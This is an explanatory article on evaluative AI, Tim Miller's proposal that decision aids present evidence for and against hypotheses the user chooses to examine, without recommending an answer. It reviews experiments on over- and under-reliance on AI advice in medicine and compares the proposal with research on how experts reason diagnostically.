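# Evaluative AI and hypothesis-driven decision support

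## What goes wrong when a decision aid simply recommends an answer?

Evaluative AI is an approach to designing computer systems that help people make decisions. These systems present the evidence for and against the options a person is considering, without necessarily recommending one, and leave the choice to that person. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, named the approach in 2023. Some researchers call it hypothesis-driven support because the user starts with a hypothesis, such as that a patient has pneumonia or that a house will sell for a high price, and asks for the evidence on it.

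Miller offered evaluative AI as an alternative to the usual arrangement, recommendation-driven support. In that arrangement, a system trained on past cases predicts the answer, and a person accepts or overrules the prediction and is responsible either way. The recommendation often comes with an explanation of why the system arrived at it. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave medical students a typical case, in which they had to choose one of five drugs to lower the blood fats of a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack five years earlier. The recommendation reads 70% atorvastatin, 30% fenofibrate. The explanation below it is that a patient at such high risk should get a statin, the class atorvastatin belongs to, before anything else.

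### Two ways to rely badly

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, as when the student accepts its recommendation of atorvastatin but the right drug is fenofibrate. Under-reliance means departing from the system when it is right, as when atorvastatin is the right drug and the student sees the recommendation but picks fenofibrate anyway. Both terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) stresses this distinction because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

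Over-reliance is closely related to anchoring, the habit of giving too much weight to the first answer one sees or forms. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it. A pathologist who would have put a tissue sample at 40% tumour cells, but says 55% after seeing a system's 60%, may have anchored on the 60. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to make such estimates on 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction in view. The AI's number counted for nearly as much in the final estimate as the expert's own first one. Combining the two is reasonable in itself, since averaging independent estimates usually helps, and the experts did improve overall. But in about 7% of cases, a wrong prediction overturned a judgment that the expert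 had got right unaided.

The Brier score measures how sure people were as well as whether they were right. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used a form of it for a house-price task. It takes the probability a person put on their answer, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages over the questions. Lower is better and 0 is perfect. Suppose someone prices three houses and is 90% sure of the first and right, 60% sure of the second and right, and 80% sure of the third and wrong. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which average to 0.27. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying "50%" every time, because they were confident in their one wrong answer.

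The squared gap can also be used to pay people for honest estimates. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely and states a probability p should expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7. Khanna and colleagues paid their students by a rule of this type.

### Following a wrong answer

Even very experienced radiologists can rely too much on a recommended answer. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers simulated the suggestions and made the first ten correct to build the radiologists' confidence, so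 the results measure how people respond to advice labelled as AI, not how often a real tool would mislead them.

Khanna and colleagues tested what an explanation adds to real AI advice. Their 257 students, in the fourth to sixth year of a medical course in Wuhan, each worked through 15 prescription cases. For each case they divided 100 points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o (an OpenAI language model, since superseded), and divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, and the students had scored 61.7% alone in a warm-up test, so relying on the advice was generally sensible. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the model's reasoning.

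Accuracy in this experiment is the probability a student finally assigned to the correct drug. Explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong.

The 14.3% is already dismal, even without explanations. Some of it must come from difficulty, since the questions GPT-4o gets wrong are probably hard for students too. But wrong recommendations also led students to abandon correct answers. Among students whose own first choice had been correct, 35.7% stayed with the right drug after a wrong recommendation with no explanation, and 21.3% did when they saw an explanation.

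Khanna and colleagues attribute this to fluency. In their account, readers take a polished rationale as a sign that the answer is right, and their model assumes that a language model's rationales are equally polished for right and wrong drugs. To measure the effect, they used how far each student's probabilities moved to calculate how accurate the student must have thought the system was. For example, a student might give a drug a 30% probability before the system recommends it. If the system is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new information, gives 0.3 × 0.73 / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27/4), or about 82%. Students who saw explanations moved as though the system were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. At 88.2%, the same student would reach 93%. Without explanations,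 the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, so students gave even a bare recommendation somewhat too much credit.

On balance the explanations still helped. Weighting the gain and the loss by how often the advice was right gives a net improvement of 3.3 points. With effects of this size, explanations would do more harm than good only if the system were wrong more than about 56% of the time. But this average gives every mistake equal weight, even though some prescribing errors are more harmful than others.

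Showing percentages instead of a flat recommendation did not solve the problem either. Khanna and colleagues describe percentages as amplifying the harm, because when the advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points in that format and by 3.1 points with a flat recommendation. This is a little misleading, because students who saw percentages with an explanation still finished with 11.6% on the right drug, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a flat recommendation with an explanation.

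*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that an AI's wrong labels also misled qualified physicians, who had the means to catch the error. Each of 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided, one patient at a time, whether to give a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of treated patients recovered and 20% of untreated ones did. The physicians learned each outcome immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "high-sensitivity" group and 56% of the "low-sensitivity" group. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 and 51 out of 100 for the two groups, when the correct figure for both was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without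 the drug. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct figure was zero.

Part of the problem is that the physicians' own choices shaped the evidence they saw. A physician who treats 89% of thirty patients leaves about three untreated, too few to learn much about what happens without the drug.

Neither experiment included a group of physicians who worked without labels, so the belief in a useless drug cannot be attributed entirely to the AI. People readily see a cure where most patients would have recovered anyway. The labels do account for the gap of roughly 20 points between two sets of identical patients. Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to a classification may be reasonable for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease and has no reason to think the system is untested. That seems right for the first few patients but is harder to defend after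 sixty.

### Ignoring a good one

Doctors err in the other direction too. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. Each physician read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimated the probability that each patient had one. They then saw a positive or negative test result and gave a new estimate. For some physicians the result came from a urine dipstick, a familiar strip test, and for the others it came from a hypothetical AI tool. The study described both tests as giving a positive result in 80% of infected patients and a negative result in 60% of uninfected patients. A doctor who starts at 50% should therefore move to 67% after a positive result from either test and to 25% after a negative one.

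The dipstick result moved physicians' beliefs by 18.48 percentage points on average, and the AI result moved them 7.63 points (41%) less. Much of this gap came from physicians who largely ignored the tool. In the AI group, 34.1% shifted by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 6.7% of the dipstick group. After a negative result, physicians who had meant to prescribe an antibiotic were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop it if the result came from the AI rather than the dipstick.

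Since the patients were invented and had no true diagnosis, this is under-reliance only relative to the dipstick, and it doesn't show that any physician misjudged a particular patient. The physicians may also have had a good reason to discount the AI result, because the tool drew on the patient's medical history and they had just read some of it. A later stage of the survey counts against this explanation. Physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and Huang and colleagues told some of them that the tool had already taken the dipstick into account and others that it had not. The two groups changed their beliefs by almost the same amount. Physicians who overlook a redundancy they have just been told about are unlikely to have corrected for one earlier without being told.

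These results do not contradict those of Vinas and colleagues. Their physicians faced an unknown disease with only a label and the outcomes to go on, whereas the Danish physicians knew the disease well and could compare the new tool with an old one. In their written reasons, the Danish physicians who used the AI result mentioned its accuracy or the extra data behind it, while those who ignored it mentioned general distrust and not being able to see how the tool reached its result.

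### Explanations as a cure

It seems that an explanation could address that last complaint, and for years researchers hoped that explanations would fix both faults. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. People who see only the system's answer can do little except compare it with their own hunch, but if they also see the reasons, they can check them. Sound reasons should then persuade sceptical users, and faulty ones should alert users who trust the system too readily.

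Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model gave the advice, and the researchers picked the cars so that it was right exactly 75% of the time. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw explanations agreed with the system somewhat more, which improved their decisions because the system was usually right. But even the best-performing group decided correctly only 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

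Similar results appear beyond used cars. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles. People who had an AI prediction with an explanation outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They outperformed people who had the prediction alone by only 0.09, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the advantage over the prediction alone shrank to 0.05 and was not statistically significant. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tested explanations and other measures. Seven found that people relied on the AI more appropriately, five found that they relied on it less appropriately, and six found no clear effect.

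Some newer results are worse than "no effect". In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence went up. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the more convincing users found an explanation, the worse they were at spotting a wrong answer.

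The most likely reason is that checking an explanation takes knowledge, and the people who most need the advice have the least of it. A student who cannot tell whether a statin should come first is poorly placed to judge a paragraph arguing that it should. The paragraph also gives reasons only for the answer already on the screen.

An alternative to explaining the system is to get people to weigh the matter themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026) puts two ideas in this category: cognitive forcing, which uses interface features such as a delay to make people think before they can accept advice, and Miller's evaluative AI. Miller's is the more radical because it can omit the recommendation altogether. Users then have no answer to anchor on, but they also lose a prediction that, in the Wuhan experiment, was right more often than the students were. Haag's figures suggest that most of the benefit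 comes from the prediction. Should a system give people the evidence and withhold its answer, and do they decide better when it does?

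## What does evaluative AI propose instead?

Miller proposed evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), a position paper that draws on other researchers' experiments and reports no new ones.

The argument starts with two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who have both shown excellent judgment. Bluster responds to a difficult decision by giving you an answer, whether confident in it or not, and then justifying it. Prudence rarely gives an opinion, but asks what you are thinking of doing, tells you what counts for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise until you decide.

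For the 68-year-old man in the Wuhan experiment, Bluster would recommend atorvastatin and explain why. Prudence would wait for the student to suggest a drug. If the student suggested fenofibrate, Prudence might reply that it lowers triglycerides, a type of blood fat, but that a man with a past heart attack normally needs a statin first.

Miller asked the audience of a talk which friend they would prefer, and only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. This is weak evidence, partly because the names suggest the expected answer. The audience could also choose Prudence without making the effort that Prudence's way of helping requires every time. The story also leaves out how often Bluster is right compared with you.

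### One decision, step by step

An evaluative system usually contains an ordinary predictive model but uses its output differently. Suppose the model behind a skin-cancer tool gives melanoma a probability of 38%, basal cell carcinoma 34%, actinic keratosis 21%, and four other diagnoses 7% between them. A recommending system would display "melanoma". An evaluative system could highlight the three diagnoses within 20 percentage points of the most likely one and hide the percentages. Miller suggests hiding them because people may fixate on the most likely option just as they fixate on a recommendation. The system can also add options the person has not thought of.

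The person then picks a hypothesis to examine. It need not be one of the highlighted ones, since the proposal calls for evidence on every option, even those the model rates as very unlikely. The system shows the findings for and against the hypothesis. It can also compare two hypotheses directly, for example by showing the evidence that favors basal cell carcinoma over melanoma.

After that the user moves on to another hypothesis, goes back to an earlier one or decides. Miller sketches several tools for this stage. The user could change an input and see how the evidence shifts, or mark the findings that seem to support a diagnosis. In the second case, the system would point out strong findings against that diagnosis, along with other diagnoses that the marked findings also support. At the end the user would record the decision, the reasons for it and the rejected alternatives. The record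 should include evidence that only the user has, such as how the lesion felt to the touch.

Miller describes the aim as helping people "access the information they want, when they want it". He calls the arrangement machine-in-the-loop, a reversal of "human in the loop". The person runs the decision, and the machine contributes when asked.

### The skin-lesion mock-up

Miller illustrated the idea with a drawing of a simple screen for diagnosing skin lesions. It uses the seven categories from a 2018 public competition in automated prediction run by ISIC, an archive of skin images. Three appear in bold as likely: melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer; basal cell carcinoma, a common one that rarely spreads; and actinic keratosis, a rough patch from sun damage that can become cancerous. The other four, including the ordinary mole (melanocytic nevus), are usually harmless.

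Slides for a later talk, Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!*, show the text on the screen. The patient reports itching and bleeding, and the lesion has changed colour. Under the heading "Your hypothesis", the user has selected basal cell carcinoma. The screen lists the lesion's location (the back), its colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for this hypothesis, and its asymmetric shape, recent change of colour and itching as evidence against. It does not give a diagnosis. A doctor concerned about the asymmetry might select melanoma next, and the screen would then presumably list asymmetry as evidence for it.

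The medical details of this example are only illustrative. Miller notes that the three highlighted diagnoses would be unlikely to appear together, because actinic keratosis looks quite different from the other two. The itching is also questionable as evidence against basal cell carcinoma. *Is Basal Cell Carcinoma an Itchy Tumor?* reports itching in 31.1% of patients with that cancer, and cites figures of 5.3% to 28.8% for melanoma. If the choice is between those two, itching slightly favours basal cell carcinoma. But the same article gives a 35.3% rate of itching of any kind among elderly hospital patients, so in an older person itching would hardly distinguish basal cell carcinoma from no skin cancer.

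Whether a finding counts for or against a hypothesis depends on the alternative it is compared with. If a screen lists evidence for and against in two columns but doesn't state the alternative, the user has to guess which comparison the software made.

The mock-up also gives doctors no obvious way to object that the software has misread the lesion. Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, list this among the questions the 2023 framework left open. They built a working skin-cancer prototype in which the doctor can correct a feature the software extracted from the image. The correction changes the evidence and the list of suggested diagnoses. In one example, melanoma joins the list only after the user refines the evidence.

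### How it differs from other kinds of help

Miller compares evaluative AI with four existing kinds of decision support, using six criteria adapted from a list of issues that decision researchers say any decision involves. Applied to the lesion, they are as follows:

- **Options:** does the tool help the doctor find or narrow down the candidate diagnoses?
- **Possibilities:** does it help identify what could happen under each option?
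- **Judgment:** does it help the doctor judge which of those outcomes are likely?
- **Value:** does it help work out how good or bad each outcome would be for the people affected?
- **Trade-offs:** does it help weigh the options against each other?
- **Understandability:** can the doctor tell how the tool works, and when it fails?

A bare recommendation does poorly on all of these, because it offers only some help with possibilities and judgment for a single option. Adding an explanation makes the tool easier to understand. Contrastive explanations, which answer "Why P rather than Q?" instead of "Why P?", come closest to evaluative AI. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. Someone who asks why it is not a magpie already knows that it is a bird, so pointing to the beak and feathers doesn't help. A useful answer mentions a difference,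 such as the magpie's white colouring.

Evaluative AI still contrasts options, but the machine's own answer doesn't have to be one of them. A system that recommends a diagnosis might explain why it ranks melanoma above basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. If a biopsy then rules out melanoma, the explanation doesn't help the doctor choose between the other two. It also leaves out any evidence against melanoma or for the alternatives. Miller describes this kind of explanation as an attempt to persuade.

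A better choice of contrast doesn't remove that limitation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a second model to predict a person's likely answer, and explained the AI's choice by comparing it with that answer. People learned more from this than from one-sided explanations, but the system still recommended an answer and gave reasons in favor of it.

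Interpretable models, such as a short checklist that adds up points, are simple enough for a person to follow. Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should use only these models. Miller accepts that they are understandable but doubts that this is enough to support decisions. A doctor who can see exactly how a checklist leads to a diagnosis of melanoma must still work out alone what it implies about the other diagnoses.

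Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of cognitive forcing on people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. Others had to answer first and could then revise, and a third group had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance, though people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. In Miller's view, this is still Bluster's approach with a delay, because the explanation covers only the AI's suggestion.

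The two approaches also treat intuition differently. Cognitive forcing aims to interrupt quick, intuitive thinking, whereas Miller wants to use it, arguing that an expert's first hunches are often good hypotheses. This claim depends on theories of how experts reason.

The table gives Miller's ratings. "Partly" means that the help covers the recommended option only.

| Kind of support | Options | Possibilities | Judgment | Value | Trade-offs | Understandability |
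|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Recommendation with explanation | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Interpretable model | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Cognitive forcing | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Evaluative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are based on argument rather than measurement. They concern what each design makes available, which a person may ignore. The proposal predictably scores well on criteria that its author selected, although it fails one of them. None of the five helps with value. Whether a frail 90-year-old should have surgery for a slow-growing cancer depends on what the patient wants, which a list of findings about the lesion doesn't include.

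The "yes" for understandability seems too generous. The criterion is whether people can tell how the tool works and when it fails. A list of evidence about the lesion helps a doctor understand the lesion, but it doesn't explain why the software put itching in the "against" column.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for evaluative AI comes down to this:

1. Recommendations, with or without explanations, take control away from the person who has to decide.
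2. Recommendations do not fit the way people actually make decisions.
3. Evidence about whichever options the person chooses to examine gives back control and does fit.
4. Therefore evidence on request should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

A doctor can always reject a recommendation, but loses the choice of which options to get help with. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma and is told "melanoma" can learn a lot about melanoma but very little about the original suspicion. The claim about control seems right in this sense, but it doesn't follow that the doctor will decide worse, because the system's choice of which diagnosis to examine may be better than the doctor's.

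The claim about fit rests on the difference between explaining a case and explaining the software's advice about it. A doctor looking at a lesion is trying to explain the lesion, and the hypotheses are diseases. Once the software outputs "melanoma" with an explanation, the doctor also has to explain why it gave that answer, and the hypotheses are now about how the software reached it. Miller argues that explainable AI has mostly served the second task, when decision makers need help with the first. Working from observations to the hypothesis that best explains them is called abductive reasoning, and the claim that people decide this way comes from philosophy and from field studies of experts.

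This is the strongest part of the paper, and it helps explain the Wuhan results. The students could assess how convincing an explanation sounded without comparing the five drugs for the patient.

Miller then concludes that evaluative AI mitigates over-reliance and under-reliance because there is no recommendation to follow. This step is weaker, because people can also rely too heavily on evidence. If the software misreads the lesion's shape, a doctor who trusts its columns can reach the wrong diagnosis without any recommendation. A doctor who sees six findings in one column and one in the other will probably read that as advice. The shortlist is advice too. If the probabilities in the example above are accurate, the true diagnosis would be one of the four dimmed options in 7% of such cases, and a doctor who looked only at the three highlighted options would miss it.

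Under-reliance may also persist. A physician who ignores an AI test result out of general distrust has no obvious reason to trust the same software's list of findings. Evaluative AI would presumably help only if evidence is easier to check than a verdict. That is true of some evidence, such as a lesion being on the back, but less true of evidence that requires judgment, such as whether its shape is asymmetric enough to matter.

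### How much does the system hold back?

Evaluative AI does not *necessarily* give recommendations, but some designs do. One design in Miller's list of ideas for future research waits until the user picks an answer, then offers its preferred alternatives if the disagreement is strong enough. Miller's group at the University of Queensland now describes its medical imaging tools similarly, as intervening only when high-confidence evidence contradicts the clinician's diagnosis. In the few cases where such a tool intervenes, it behaves much like a recommender.

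Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) move further from the original proposal in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, which defines the task as ranking the hypotheses by the evidence for and against each one. In their example, for a patient with symptoms such as a high fever and a cough, antiviral drugs and antibiotics each get a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31. They say that the ranking shows the system's preferences and is not a final decision, but a recommendation was never a final decision either. A user who sees a ranked list with a clear winner can still fix on the top entry, and the 2023 paper suggested hiding probabilities because of this same worry. The example doesn't show the problem because its top two treatments are tied.

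Others use the term more loosely. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed a Norwegian team whose software estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The researchers interpret the project through evaluative AI because clinicians came to trust the software once they could check its predictions against their own assessments. The software still gives a prediction, as a number from 0 to 1, but its timing is close to Miller's idea because the clinicians saw the number only after they had decided on treatment.

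So "evaluative" covers at least three designs: systems that give no answer, rank the answers, or give their answer late. An experiment on one design is poor evidence about the others.

### Where it is meant to apply

Miller proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a human is accountable for the result and there is time to explore the options. Recommendations may be better for low-stakes choices, decisions under time pressure and decisions made at scale. For example, a bank that checks millions of card payments a day can't have someone weigh the evidence on each one.

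These conditions don't always occur together. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms all morning makes frequent high-stakes decisions, with about a minute for each. The paper gives no rule for such cases, which are common in medicine, its main example.

Evaluative AI systems still need a predictive model, and existing explanation techniques, such as finding similar past cases or measuring how much each input matters, can produce the evidence. Although Miller calls explainable AI dead in the paper's title, he rejects only the practice of justifying a recommendation, and only for some situations.

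### Two limits that Miller concedes

People may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. Miller had watched expert board-game players use an AI assistant and found that many did not really engage with its recommendations or the reasons for them. He predicts that people will be more willing to use a tool that they control and that follows the way they already think. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested this idea and found limited engagement with the evidence.

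The other limit is mental effort. A recommendation gives a doctor one diagnosis to consider. In the mock-up, basal cell carcinoma alone comes with seven findings, so a doctor who examined all three highlighted diagnoses in the same detail would have 21 entries to consider. Miller notes that a shortlist still leaves less to think about than having no tool, and that a good design could put the most important findings first. Even so, he expects experiments to find that people choose the option with less work and get worse results, and he suggests that designers may have to accept tools that users like less. Even a hospital that requires its doctors to open such a tool can't easily make them read both columns.

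## Does this match how experts reason?

Miller's claim that evaluative AI fits the way people already think can be checked against research on how experts reason.

### Explaining a surprise

Miller borrows the idea of abductive reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and divides it into five steps. For example, someone finds the kitchen floor wet (observation). They think of a leaking pipe, a spilled bucket or rain through the window (hypotheses). The window is shut and the cupboard under the sink is damp, so the pipe looks more likely (judging plausibility). They accept the leaking pipe as the explanation for now (resolution), and reconsider if the floor is still wet after a plumber has mended the pipe (extension).

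Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people such as fire commanders make decisions, describes something similar in Data/Frame theory. A frame is the explanation a person currently holds, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis. It determines what the person looks for and how they interpret each finding. When the data fit the frame badly, the person may revise it. Suppose a driver expects a church just after a bridge. The driver watches for a church and pays no attention to a garage. If no church appears, the driver can decide that someone must have pulled it down, or start to wonder whether it was the right bridge.

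Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, developed the theory during a three-year project for the US Army, which included 14 real cases of drivers losing their way. They list six things people do with a frame: seek one, elaborate it, question it, compare it with a rival, replace it, or preserve it by explaining away facts that don't fit. The first one or two important cues act as anchors, affecting which frame a person adopts and therefore what they look for next.

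In one experiment, six expert and six novice officers read reports from peacekeepers in Bosnia, one at a time. One set of reports together suggested that bad sewage in a refugee camp had caused a cholera outbreak, which spread as people moved to another camp. Experts made more connections between the reports, but both groups reasoned in the same way. Sieck and colleagues concluded that there was little point in teaching novices to think like experts, since the novices were already trying to but lacked the experts' knowledge.

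Evaluative AI fits this picture in one respect, since the user starts with a frame, asks for data that bear on it, and can drop it if the data fit badly. But if experts and novices share the same process, novices already use the process the tool supports, so it would have to help them by supplying knowledge.

### A few hypotheses, formed early

Studies of doctors led to a similar conclusion. In the early 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues at Michigan State University, and another group at McMaster University in Canada, watched doctors and students examine people playing patients. Some thought aloud as they worked, and others went through a videotape afterwards. Both research teams described what they called the hypothetico-deductive method. Within minutes, a doctor thinks of several possible diagnoses, works out what else should be true if each were correct, and looks for those findings.

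*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) includes a case that shows the method. An anaesthetist takes over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs her appendix out. She is on a ventilator, and her blood oxygen starts to fall. She might be having an asthma attack, have a collapsed lung, need more muscle relaxant, or have mucus partly blocking her breathing tube. Both this list and the process of narrowing it are called differential diagnosis. Each problem would produce different signs. If the tube is blocked, for example, the anaesthetist will have trouble passing anything down it. At least one finding contradicts each explanation except the mucus.

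Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to rule out the others. An anaesthetist would make this error by deciding on asthma at the first low oxygen reading and continuing to treat asthma while the oxygen fell. Experience doesn't clearly protect people from this error. When Sieck and colleagues asked people to judge whether an Afghan governor was hostile to the United States, 59% of officers with field experience said they should wait for more information, compared with 30% of laypeople. But the officers were also more confident in their judgments.

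Real differential diagnoses seem to be short. Hausmann, Zulian and colleagues (2016), in *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, followed 11 junior doctors through 55 cases in an emergency department and counted an average of 3.2 suspected diagnoses per case. Miller's skin-lesion screen highlights about the same number of options.

The hypothetico-deductive account describes both good and bad diagnosticians, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. In *Research in clinical reasoning*, Norman (2005) reviewed the early studies and reported that experts formed better hypotheses than novices, but not more of them or more quickly. The accuracy of those early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. Success on one case only weakly predicted success on the next, with correlations of around 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and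 1 a perfect one. A general skill at testing hypotheses should produce more consistent results across cases. The doctors' success seems to have depended mostly on what they knew about the particular disease.

### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked tube

Jenny Rudolph gave the falling-oxygen case to 39 advanced trainees in anaesthesia, in a simulated operating room with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Rudolph tracked what they said and did, reviewed the videos with them, and sorted them into four groups. Nine doctors made the right diagnosis, and seven of them fixed the problem. The figures below for diagnoses and steps are averages. Steps are the different treatments and tests a doctor worked through for a diagnosis.

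| Group | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Steps per diagnosis | Fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled: hardly began | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated: stuck to one wrong idea | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| "Vagabonds": jumped between ideas | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive: followed ideas through | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7 |

The 17 doctors classed as vagabonds followed the usual advice against premature closure, which is to consider more possibilities, and none of them helped the patient. Miller concludes that the best doctors jump to an early conclusion and then look for evidence against it, while those who keep an open mind do little better than those who fixate. This is a good argument for a tool that shows evidence against the user's hypothesis.

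The figures support only part of that reading. The successful group considered five diagnoses on average, more than the fixated group, so they didn't just settle on their first idea. Unlike the other doctors, they worked through the tests and treatments for an idea before they dropped it. Rudolph also grouped the doctors by how they behaved and did not assign them to a method. The more knowledgeable doctors may have known both which steps to take and what was wrong. If so, pushing the others to take more steps might not have saved the patient.

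Morrison and colleagues built a computer simulation to explain the pattern. Their simulated doctor has three wrong diagnoses to consider before the right one, and pays less attention to new findings as confidence in the current diagnosis grows. When this effect is strong, the doctor never leaves the first diagnosis. When it is weak, the doctor reaches the right diagnosis but drops it before tests can confirm it. The doctor gets it right when the effect is moderate. The researchers adjusted the model to reproduce what Rudolph saw and concede that other settings could do so too, so the simulation offers only a possible explanation.

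If the explanation is right, it suggests both a risk and a benefit of evaluative AI. Putting the next hypothesis one click away makes it easy to wander between hypotheses. But in the simulation, faster testing turned a vagabond into a successful doctor, and a tool that shows the evidence at once should speed up checking. Doctors in the operating room, unlike those using the skin-lesion screen, also had to try something to get the decisive information. Two columns of existing findings would not include the result of a test that nobody had done, so a tool for this kind of problem would need to suggest the next test.

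### When the expert just knows

The finding hardest to reconcile with the claim of natural fit comes from *Diagnostic reasoning strategies and diagnostic success* (Coderre, Mandin and colleagues, 2003). Experts and non-experts diagnosed written gastroenterology cases and explained their reasoning. The odds of a correct diagnosis were significantly higher when they used pattern recognition (seeing at once what the case is) than when they used hypothetico-deductive reasoning.

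Miller cites this result to defend intuition. But the method that did worse was to go through the candidate diagnoses and weigh each one, which is what an evaluative screen prompts people to do.

People did better when they used intuition, but also when they used a scheme, a mental decision tree for a type of complaint. For difficulty in swallowing, the first question is whether the patient has trouble starting to swallow or whether food sticks a few seconds later. If food sticks, the next question is whether this happens only with solids, which points to a blockage, or also with liquids, which points to faulty muscle movement. This reasoning is deliberate, and it starts from the symptoms rather than a list of diseases.

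Neither result shows that weighing hypotheses makes people worse. A related study, *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies* (Coderre, Harasym and colleagues, 2004), explains how the researchers identified each method. Twenty gastroenterologists and 20 final-year students answered eight questions and then told two judges how they had reached each answer. The judges recorded pattern recognition when someone had gone straight to a diagnosis and barely considered the others, and hypothetico-deductive reasoning when they had gone through the options one by one. The specialists went through the options for 10 of their 160 answers, and the students for 69 of 160. The students did so for 27 of 40 answers about diarrhoea, the most complex topic, but for only 12 of 40 about difficulty in swallowing.

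People weigh the options one by one when they don't know the answer. This method will therefore be associated with wrong answers even if it helps, just as crutches are associated with walking badly. The 2003 study adjusted for expertise and type of complaint, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because a student may recognise one case of diarrhoea at once and have no idea what is causing the next.

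Evaluative AI is built around weighing hypotheses, so it may still fit only hard or unfamiliar cases. Elstein, whose work had made the hypothetico-deductive account famous, later gave up much of it. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, concluded that experienced doctors probably test hypotheses explicitly only in difficult cases and recognise the rest. Christine McGuire had made the same objection in 1985, in a passage quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*. She argued that if a diagnosis "pops" into a doctor's head moments after meeting the patient, the doctor is matching patterns, not testing hypotheses. A dermatologist who recognises a basal cell carcinoma on sight, for example, would not need to consult the software.

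Which cases are hard depends on the doctor. Nearly all cases are hard for students, so they should have the most use for the tool. But their hypotheses are also the worst, and the proposal relies on the user to choose what to examine. A shortlist of likely diagnoses would help them choose.

Miller, drawing on Klein, replies that experts use intuition to form a likely hypothesis, then test it against the evidence using both intuition and analysis. On this view, the tool is useful once the dermatologist has made an instant diagnosis, when they need to see the evidence against it.

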